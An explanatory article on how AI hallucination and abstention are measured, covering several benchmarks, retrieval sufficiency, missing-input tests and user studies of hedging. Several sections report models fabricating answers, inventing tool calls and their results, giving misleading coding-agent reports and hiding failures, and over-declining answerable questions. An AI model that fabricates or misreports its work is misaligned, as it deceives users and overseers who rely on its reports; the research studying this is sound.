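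Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68% and a hallucination rate of 70%. It failed to get 32% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 70% of those, or 22.4% of all questions. Its index is 68 − 22.4, or about 46. If none of its answers were partly correct, about three quarters of the answers it gave were right, so the 70% does not mean that seven in ten answers were false.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 on October 27, 2026. The firm removed the questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, revised ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones. The new set has 3,000 private questions, and the firm runs each model on them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models score 2 points lower on average than in the first version, but the median drop is only 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest.

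The firm also released a new public subset, which developers can use to test their own models. Across 86 models, the correlation between the public and private scores was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

### Scores at launch and in late 2026

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models (Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4) had an index above zero, the score a program would get for declining every question.

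Scores have risen a lot since then. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

No GPT model was in the top three on any of these measures. OpenAI's best recent result is from the September 2026 board for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the first version, where GPT-6 Astra led with an index of 44, one point ahead of Fable. Astra's accuracy was at most 65%, the third-best figure on that board, so it was wrong on at most about 21% of the questions.

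The published figures are enough to calculate what the leading models did with every 100 questions. The table compares two of these models with three from the launch. I-values and shares are rounded, so a row may not add up to exactly 100.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
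| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |

Fable's 69% follows from its accuracy and index. Because both are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%.

Fable and Claude 4.5 Haiku both gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, yet Fable's hallucination rate is 69% and Haiku's is 26%. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which was 32 per 100 for Fable and 84 for Haiku. The two models took different versions of the test, but most models score about the same on both. A user who asked 100 such questions would get roughly as many wrong answers from Fable as from Haiku, and 52 more right ones.

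Fable's high rate still reflects a real weakness. When it didn't have the right answer, it usually answered anyway, while Haiku usually declined. The scores alone can't confirm why, but one possible reason is that a model with wide knowledge recognizes the subject of nearly every question, and familiar names can switch off its tendency to decline, as they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a model can have broad knowledge and still decline to answer. It gets about 9 fewer questions right than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong. Excluding partly correct answers, about 93% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 76% for Fable. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does little harm (an error penalty below about 0.5).

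The highest accuracy rose over the year, from 39% at launch to 67% for Fable by September. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 at 57% in spring 2026. The most accurate models also give fewer wrong answers, down from 49% of questions for GPT-5 to about 22% for Fable. The hallucination rate fell only from 81% to about 69%, so it doesn't reflect most of this improvement.

### How to win on the hallucination rate alone

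The hallucination rate is useful only alongside accuracy or the index, because a program that always declines has a rate of 0%. On the September 2026 board, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. It has about one billion parameters, far too few to store many expert-level facts, so it must have declined nearly every question.

Other measures have the same weakness. Artificial Analysis (2026) also tests whether models give the same answer to reworded versions of a question. Mammoth 27B scored 96 out of 100, partly because it consistently declined with high confidence.

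Version 5 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests and gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for non-hallucination, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. If Fable cut its hallucination rate from 69% to Carbon's 11% without losing accuracy, its composite score would rise by only 2.9 points. A high composite score is therefore weak evidence that a model declines when it should. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, leads the ranking with a score of 65 on Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page, but it could have reached that score with a high or low hallucination rate.

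The formula can even lower a model's score when the model learns something. Suppose a model answers 68 questions correctly and 22 incorrectly, declines 10, and then learns the answer to one it used to decline. Its hallucination rate rises by 2.2 points, from 22/32 to 22/31. The composite gains 0.10 points for accuracy but loses 0.11 for hallucination, so it falls slightly. The AA-Omniscience index would rise by a full point in the same case.

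A test can also score the confidence a model states. For a separate set of decision tests, Artificial Analysis now uses 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²), where p is the model's confidence in its answer and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the RLCR training reward, shifted and scaled to run from 0 to 100, so it rewards honest confidence in the same way.

### AbstentionBench

AA-Omniscience doesn't show what a model does when nobody could answer the question as asked. For example, a user might write that a vet prescribed their dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and ask how much to give her, without mentioning her weight. The model should ask for the weight or point out that it is missing.

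For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 existing datasets and built a test from 20 of them, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six groups: no known answer, a false premise, an answer that may have changed since the model's training, dependence on personal opinion, missing context and unclear intent. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems. They also kept the original problems, so the test can detect when a model declines answerable questions.

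They count a reply as declining if it avoids a definitive answer. This includes "I don't know" as well as partial answers and answers with caveats, which would often count as hedged under stricter definitions.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Precision was generally high, so declining too often was not the main problem. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters and found that size had almost no effect on average recall.

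This test produced the finding that training for reasoning made two models 24% worse at declining. Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long the reasoning models could think, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more thinking, accuracy rose, but recall stayed flat on one set of math problems and fell on another. In some cases, the model invented the missing numbers and solved the problem using them.

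The models' reasoning often contained doubts that didn't appear in the final answer. When the grader could also read the reasoning, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but its precision fell because some of these models are trained to question themselves even when they are on the right track. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found in its own experiments that reasoning models often have an internal sense that a problem can't be solved but don't say so.

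The evidence on cause is suggestive. The test included copies of Tülu 3, a family of open models, saved after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples and on preferences mostly improved recall, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, reduced recall, which fits the account of how a reward of 1 or 0 discourages declining. But varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, the only closed reasoning model tested, gave mixed results.

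### What newer models have done on it

The models in the original study are now old. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* and its pages for FreshQA, QAQA and BB Known Unknowns list results from May 2026 for three newer models, which have also since been replaced. The table shows recall.

| Questions | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems that can't be solved (UMWP) | 67.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
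| Facts that have changed (FreshQA) | 35.7% | 73.2% | 19.6% |
| False assumptions (QAQA) | 59.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| No known answer (BB Known Unknowns) | 95.7% | 100% | 82.6% |

All three models answered about a third or more of the unsolvable math problems. They declined none of the solvable ones and got at least 95% of them right.

These percentages are consistent with samples of only 53, 56, 27 and 23 unanswerable questions. If those are the sample sizes, GPT-5.2's lead on the math problems comes from three questions and means little. The gap on changed facts is much too large to be luck, but it may not reflect better judgment in general, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the weakest of the three models on false assumptions.

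The same pages include a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with *TIAR* (2026), a method for teaching models to decline. It scored 71.4% on changed facts, far above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and 56.6% on the math problems. This supports the finding that a model's size matters less than its training. Newer models also struggle when they have to withhold an action instead of an answer. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 59.5% and GPT-5.5 52.5%.

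### HalluLens and invented names

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with questions about facts from Wikipedia, which the models have probably seen in training, and questions about things that don't exist, which the models should decline to answer. The researchers generate new questions for each evaluation so that developers can't train on them.

The Wikipedia part has 5,000 short questions. Llama 3.1 405B declined 56.77% of them, while GPT-4o declined 4.13%. Bang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of attempted answers that were wrong, which gives 26.84% for Llama and 45.15% for GPT-4o. The last column of the table shows the rates for the same results under the AA-Omniscience definition.

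| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | HalluLens rate | AA-Omniscience rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6% | 11.6% | 56.8% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 43.3% | 4.1% | 45% | 91% |

Under one definition, GPT-4o's rate is less than twice Llama's, and under the other it is more than five times as high.

Bang and colleagues call Llama's 56.77% "false refusals", reasoning that the facts were in its training text and it should be able to answer. This is too strict, because a model doesn't retain everything in its training text, and Llama may have been right to decline many of these questions. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how often it declined questions it could have answered. Still, GPT-4o's share of correct answers was 21 percentage points higher, so Llama probably could have answered some of the questions it declined.

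For the second part, the researchers combined the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make fake ones, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". They also had language models invent businesses, events and products, and checked that a web search found nothing under those names. Llama 3.1 405B treated the inventions as real in 6.9% of cases on average, compared with 42.3% for GPT-4o and 86.4% for a small Mistral model.

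The two parts together show whether a model can tell which questions to decline or just declines often. Llama 3.1 70B declined 52% of the Wikipedia questions and treated 24% of the invented names as real. Its successor of the same size, Llama 3.3 70B, declined only 20% and treated 41% as real. It answered more often in both parts, including when it should have declined. The 405B model treated fewer invented names as real than Llama 3.1 70B did, while declining only slightly more of the Wikipedia questions, so it seems better at telling real subjects from invented ones.

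Gemma models declined every question about invented medicines, but they also refuse to discuss real ones, so some of the apparent caution had nothing to do with knowledge.

The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research (HZI) in Germany tested more models, giving 57 of them 200 invented two-part Latin species names. According to HZI's *Score Calculation*, a model gets 3 points for declining, 2 for claiming limited knowledge, 1 for moderate knowledge and 0 for extensive knowledge, averaged over all the names. The best models gave moderate or extensive made-up information for at most 0.5% of the names, and the worst did so for about 65%. If limited answers count as partial hallucinations, the range is about 0.5% to 92%.

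Frontier models have therefore nearly solved this task, but completely unfamiliar names are the easy case. A model that declined every biology question would also score a perfect 3, so the test would need to mix real species with the invented ones to measure over-declining.

### Errors to look for in a published score

Someone who reads that a model has a hallucination rate of 5% should check four things before relying on the number.

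1. What is it a percentage of? It could be wrong answers as a share of all questions, of attempted questions or of questions not answered correctly. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses yet another definition, the share of cases in which a model answered when it should have declined. Definitions of the error differ too. Bang and colleagues don't count an outdated answer as a hallucination if it matches the training data, while AbstentionBench expects the model to decline such questions. Even a figure from a single company can shift. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate in its announcement went from 4.2% to 2% within hours, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI said it had made fixes to give its best estimate of the model's performance. The safest approach is to get the counts of right, wrong and declined answers and calculate the rate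 again.

2. How good was the grader? Kirichenko and colleagues found that theirs, the small Llama 3.1 8B, recognized declining with 88% accuracy, though *TIAR* puts the figure at 82.3%. If a grader is 88% accurate on both kinds of reply, a model that always declines gets a recall of 88% and one that never does gets 12%, so real differences between models look smaller than they are. Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a ready-to-run version of the test, lets users choose a better grader. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares several graders and counts how often they confuse wrong answers with declined ones. It also uses different graders for training and testing, so that a model can't score well by exploiting the one it trained with. Answer keys contain mistakes as well. In HalluLens, a check of a sample found that 2.8% of the automatically written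 answers were wrong. A similar share in AA-Omniscience would hardly matter for Fable's 22 wrong answers per 100, but it could explain a good part of Carbon's 5.

3. Did the prompt invite the model to decline? AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only if they are confident, and a product without that line may get more made-up answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that describing the situations in which a model should decline raised recall without much loss of precision. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, an instruction to decline when evidence was missing led GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to decline all 100 questions in a test where declining was always right. In a separate test, the same instruction made them decline 10% of the answerable questions. The wording of the option may matter too, which is presumably why Artificial Analysis now varies its "I don't know" choice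 across ten phrasings in its decision tests. A developer should test with the prompt that the product will use.

4. Was web search on? AA-Omniscience switches it off to measure what the model remembers. A chatbot that can look things up may make far fewer errors on the same questions, so the score doesn't predict how often its users will see a false answer. It may say more about whether the model will search when it needs to. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, could suit products with search for this reason, but their test doesn't check it. A developer can run the same questions with search on and off and compare the errors that remain.

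## When the missing data should have come from a file, a search or the user

AA-Omniscience tests models without documents or tools, but many chatbots can search the web, read files and run programs. When such a chatbot lacks the data for an answer, it is often because somebody forgot to attach a file or a search returned the wrong page. This is easier to deal with than a gap in the model's memory, because the model can look through what it received and someone can usually supply what is missing.

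The model should first check whether the material is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the model should state exactly what is missing, then ask for it or name a place where the user could find it. Not every gap needs a question, as with the request about colleges in Rochester. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model fills routine gaps from context and asks only when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI also says that in Codex, its coding tool, the model can ask while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply. These are the company's claims about its own product, not test results.

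### Deciding whether the material is enough

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the model along with the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this text sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

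Documents can count as sufficient even if the answer they give is false. For example, a price list with a misprint is sufficient for a question about the price. The check is practical because a system can run it before anyone knows the right answer, but it doesn't catch errors in the documents.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to check whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer each question. Given one worked example, its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then used it to classify questions from three public collections. In MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, it classified the supplied text as insufficient for 55.4% of them.

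### Models decline less when they have something to read

The same researchers compared how often models declined with and without retrieved text.

| Model | Declined without text | Declined with text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this drop is welcome, because the text often contains the answer. But all the models also gave wrong answers to many questions when the text didn't contain enough information. Joren and colleagues suggest that simply being given text may make a model more confident. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

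A model that declined whenever the check found the text insufficient would withhold many right answers, because the leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They had learned some answers in training, and some questions had only two possible answers. In other cases the text supplied one fact and the model supplied the other.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the result of the check with the model's own confidence in a single score, and had the system decline to answer when the score fell below a threshold. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by up to about 10%. The gain varied a lot. For Gemma 27B, a smaller Google model, it was over 10% at the strictest settings on one collection and zero on MuSiQue.

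The value of a correct answer from memory depends on the product. A general assistant should give such answers. A company whose chatbot answers questions about its contracts would do better to have it decline whenever the contract lacks the answer, even if that loses some correct answers, because users will assume that the answer comes from the contract.

### Documents with other defects

Text that seems to contain an answer can still be unsuitable for answering the question. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) started with 100 questions that every frontier model they tested could answer from a Wikipedia passage. They then had language models damage the question or the passage in one of six ways.

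| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | Revenue is $10 million in one place and $12 million in another |
| Missing information | The question is about the CEO, whose name isn't in the passage |
| False premise | The question is about a company's "Mars division", which doesn't exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question is about a city's average income, and the passage has two people's salaries |
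| No factual answer | The question is which painting is more beautiful, and the passage has only their dimensions |

The catalog contains 176 ways of introducing these defects, at three strengths. A competent model should answer despite the flaw at the lowest strength and decline at the other two. The researchers kept a damaged version only if every checking model approved it. A human expert agreed with 93.1% of a sample. The researchers also built a second, harder set from questions that come with several documents.

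The tested model had to either answer or give a code for the defect, and declining counted as correct only if the code was right. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score on single passages, 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score with several documents, 47.4%.

With a score of 47.4%, some of the model's failures were cases where it declined to answer but gave the wrong reason. When models did this, they usually defaulted to "missing information". This is a smaller fault than making up an answer, but it can still waste the user's time. A user who is told that a revenue figure is missing will look for another document, when the real problem is that two documents give different figures.

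GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have declined, but it declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. The questions it should have answered all contained a slight flaw, so the 60% rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions. But real documents often contain such flaws, and a chatbot this cautious would be a nuisance in an office.

Reasoning for up to 4,096 tokens improved Claude 4 Sonnet's score on declining by less than 1 percentage point. Preference training had a larger effect in OLMo 2, a family of open models. At one model size, the score was 3.4 times as high with preference training as with fine-tuning alone, though even the largest model reached only 19.3%.

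Contradictions are also hard to catch from outside the model. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, GPT-4o-mini received ten questions with two sources that contradicted each other, and it answered all ten. The experiment then added a filter that scored each answer on whether it stayed the same when the model tried again, whether it stayed the same when the question was reworded, and how many of its words came from the supplied text. The filter still let seven of the ten answers through, because the model had picked one source and stuck to it, which made its answers look consistent and well supported. An instruction to decline when evidence is missing stopped all ten, but ten questions is a very small sample.

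### Taking the input away

A tester can also remove the input altogether. OpenAI took CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, deleted all the images and counted how often a model answered anyway. In a related test, the model had to browse the web, but every call to the browsing tool returned an error. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has these failure rates:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
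|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |

A strict format instruction, such as "Only output an integer", leaves no room to point out that there is no image. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over saying the image was missing. GPT-5.1 failed about equally often with strict and lenient formats. Strict formats explain only part of the increase in failures from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, because the failure rate also rose by 20 percentage points when the format was lenient.

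The newer model did better in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of a large sample of real traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, which includes made-up facts and false accounts of what a tool returned. A model can therefore improve on average while getting much worse in one situation, so a company whose product reads scanned invoices should run its own test with the scans removed.

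Products often need a strict format because other software reads the reply. The developer should then include a permitted value for missing data, such as "null", and tell the model when to use it. Without one, a model that lacks the data can't both follow the format and be honest.

Results from 2026 are better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which prompts mention an attachment that isn't there or contain a placeholder nobody filled in. The model avoided hallucinating in 93.8% of cases.

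In OpenAI's Broken Search Tool test, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning effort. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as its direct successor, GPT-6 Sol. A tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%, but buyers can find the actual rates in the card's charts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures come from different prompts, so they don't show which company's models are better.

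### Reporting work that never happened

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, can also invent the steps. When earlier Claude models lacked the tool a task called for, they often made up a command and its result, as if a database or command line had produced it. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that on prompts that assume a capability the model lacks, 35.1% of replies from Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% from Claude Opus 4.6 were free of such inventions. Claude Mythos Preview reached 84.8%, typically by saying that it lacked the tool and offering an alternative.

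These inventions are harder to notice than a wrong answer about a chart, because the user can look at the chart. People hand a task to an agent to avoid doing the work themselves, so they would like to accept a statement such as "All tests pass."

OpenAI's Coding Deception test counts how often a programming agent's final report misleads the user, for example by claiming that the agent completed an action, checked its work or is still working in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol produced such reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonest reports and left out the standard instructions that discourage them in its own products, so the rates in normal use should be lower.

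What counts as deception in such tests can be debatable. GPT-5.2's deception rate on an earlier version was 25.6%, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1. On some tasks, the request didn't match the code the model was given, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole missing program from scratch. OpenAI considers this unintended but arguably benign, because the model was trying to do what the user asked and didn't falsely claim success.

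Progress has not been steady either. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by the news site The New Stack that OpenAI had found in its own tests that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that it is unclear from the headline which model Astra was compared with, so this is weak evidence of the problem's size. His advice to run the tests yourself and read the changes before accepting them still holds.

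A developer can automate part of checking an agent's report. The software around the model runs the tools, so it can keep its own log of every search, file read and test run. If the agent reports a search that isn't in the log, the product can hold the report back or warn the user. This catches invented searches but not false summaries of real ones.

### When the user insists

Even a model that notices that data is missing may still make up an answer if the user demands one. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports that GPT-4o-mini made up answers to five of ten unanswerable questions that came with a demand for a confident answer. Judging by the published totals, it made up one answer to ten unanswerable questions without the demand. With so few questions, the difference could be chance. When the model was instructed to decline, it made up no answers, even when the user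 demanded one.

The instruction "Only output an integer" is another form of pressure, and it had a large effect on GPT-5.2. But in both experiments the demand was part of the original request, so they don't show how often a model says it has no figure and then gives one when the user asks again.

A developer can measure how often a model makes up an answer when a user insists. The model gets questions that the material doesn't answer, and a second model plays a user who presses for an answer with a different argument each time, such as that the deadline is close, that a rough number is fine or that another chatbot gave one. After each message, the developer counts the conversations in which the model has stated a figure as fact. The test also needs conversations in which the user supplies the missing data, to identify models that still say they lack it.

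### A missing sales figure

Suppose a sales manager uploads the northern region's reports and asks for its monthly sales in the first quarter and the total. The reports give €410,000 for January and €430,000 for February, but there is no report for March.

A fabricated reply might be: "The northern region sold €410,000 in January, €430,000 in February and €420,000 in March, for a total of €1.26 million." Two of the three monthly figures are right and all three add up to the stated total, so the invented one is hard to spot.

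A model that declines too much might reply, "I'm sorry, but I don't have enough information to answer that." It does lack the information for March and the total, but this reply also withholds two figures it could have given and leaves the manager to work out what is missing.

A good reply would be: "The northern region sold €410,000 in January and €430,000 in February, a total of €840,000. I can't find a March report in your files, so I can't give you the March figure or the total for the quarter. Could you upload it? Whoever sent you the other two probably has it." The manager gets everything the files support and learns which file is missing and who might have it.

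Suppose the manager answers that the slide is due in ten minutes and needs a number. Repeating that there is no March report would be honest but not very useful. The model could instead reply: "I still don't have the March report. If March matched the average of January and February, the quarter would total about €1.26 million. I'd mark that as an estimate, or show the €840,000 for the first two months."

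This is the same total as in the fabricated reply. If March sales turn out to be €300,000, both replies will be €120,000 too high. But the manager who got the estimate knows it relies on an assumption about March and can correct it if March is usually a slow month, while the manager who got the fabricated reply has no reason to question it.

If the manager writes back that March sales were €300,000, the model should give a total of €1.14 million and note that the March figure came from the manager, not from a report.

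## How users respond to answers given with doubt

A hedged answer, such as a March sales figure labeled as an estimate, helps users only if the hedge changes what they do with the answer. To find out whether hedges work, researchers measure both what people say about a system and what they do with its answers, and these two measures can move in opposite directions.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers measure it by asking people questions, usually answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Some questionnaires separate trust beliefs, such as whether people think the system is competent and honest, from trust intentions, meaning whether they want to use it. Reliance is behavior, such as how often people accept the system's answers. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

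Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets six right. If it doesn't hedge, a user accepts all ten answers, makes six good decisions and rates the chatbot 5 out of 5 for trust. Now suppose it hedges the four wrong answers and one right one, and the user rejects every hedged answer. The trust rating falls to 3 and the user accepts only five answers, but nine of the ten decisions are good. If the chatbot had instead hedged three right answers and two wrong ones, the user would still have accepted five answers, but only five decisions would have been good. Both hedging chatbots could get the same score on a trust survey.

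### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the web. Three of the four groups also saw AI answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose them so that half were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups that saw AI answers, half of the answers opened with doubt, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

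| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Trust beliefs (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Trust intentions (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people less confident in the AI's answers and less keen to use the system, but the share of questions they answered correctly rose by about 9 percentage points. They still thought the system was about as competent and honest as before. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects on agreement, confidence and correctness, all small enough to be due to chance.

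The participants' explanations suggest why the wording mattered. Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the limits of the AI (21%, compared with 7% for impersonal hedges). Those who saw impersonal hedges more often thought that the question was hard or that the sources conflicted. They may have had less reason to look elsewhere if they concluded that nobody knew the answer.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was right. The hedges probably helped because people were relying too much on a system that was wrong half the time, so almost any extra caution was useful. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered the share of correct decisions from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, random first-person hedges would help only with a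 system that is wrong more than about 26% of the time. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, they would lead to about 2 fewer correct decisions per 100. These estimates are rough because the differences behind them are small, but they show why the result doesn't justify hedging at random in an accurate model.

People who saw hedged AI answers did no better than people without AI. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI answered 65% correctly, compared with 33% for people who saw unhedged AI answers.

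### Putting the hedge in the right place

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond when hedges do mark the errors. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI model picked one. The participants couldn't see the piece and had to judge from the model's message whether it was the right one. With the model's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong picks and couldn't tell the right picks from the wrong ones.

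The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to each message, plus a hedge on picks they knew to be wrong. Acceptance of wrong picks fell to 36%, and participants still accepted 74% of the correct ones. But a real product has no advance record of which answers are wrong. The researchers also tried placing hedges according to the model's uncertainty, which predicted its errors only slightly better than chance. Those hedges could do more harm than good.

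Hedging every answer fails for a similar reason. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. If it hedges 15 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, a hedged answer is wrong 65% of the time and an unhedged one 6% of the time, so the user knows which ones to check. If it hedges all 100, a hedged answer is wrong 20% of the time, which is the model's overall error rate. The user may become more cautious in general, but can't tell which answers to check.

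### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

Even when a model has a useful internal signal of its accuracy, its ordinary answers may not convey it. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from older OpenAI and Google models. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's internal probability.

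People thought the models were more accurate than they were. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its actual accuracy and how well the user's confidence does. People reading the explanations were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78.

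A second experiment varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. People's confidence fell when the model wrote "I am not sure" and rose when the explanation was longer. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest replies had about nine words and no reasoning. People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with the shortest replies (0.57).

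The researchers then estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy and they were better at spotting doubtful answers.

Yet the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer. When they overruled the model, they were right on 33% of the questions and the model on 39%. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people could search the web, and those who saw first-person hedges searched more often when an answer was hedged. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can check it, ask someone else or put off the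 decision.

### Confidence labels and percentages

A product can also show confidence next to the answer instead of in its wording. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about such indicators, surveyed 1,000 US users and ran an experiment with 5,151 more.

Participants in one interview study all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. This matters because someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will check less than someone who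 reads it as a 15% chance of error.

In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the starting dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong dose was five times the right one. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence as a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a sentence accompanied by sources. Others had only source icons, or no indicator.

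People rated answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and answers with a low-confidence signal 3.62. This gap is small, but it is about the same size as the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers. On average, people considered even answers with a low-confidence signal more accurate than not.

The researchers then told the participants whether the answer was correct. Trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong, and the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. Indicators can still be useful, since people need them most before they know whether an answer is right, but the result suggests that a company can't expect a confidence label to protect its reputation once users discover an error.

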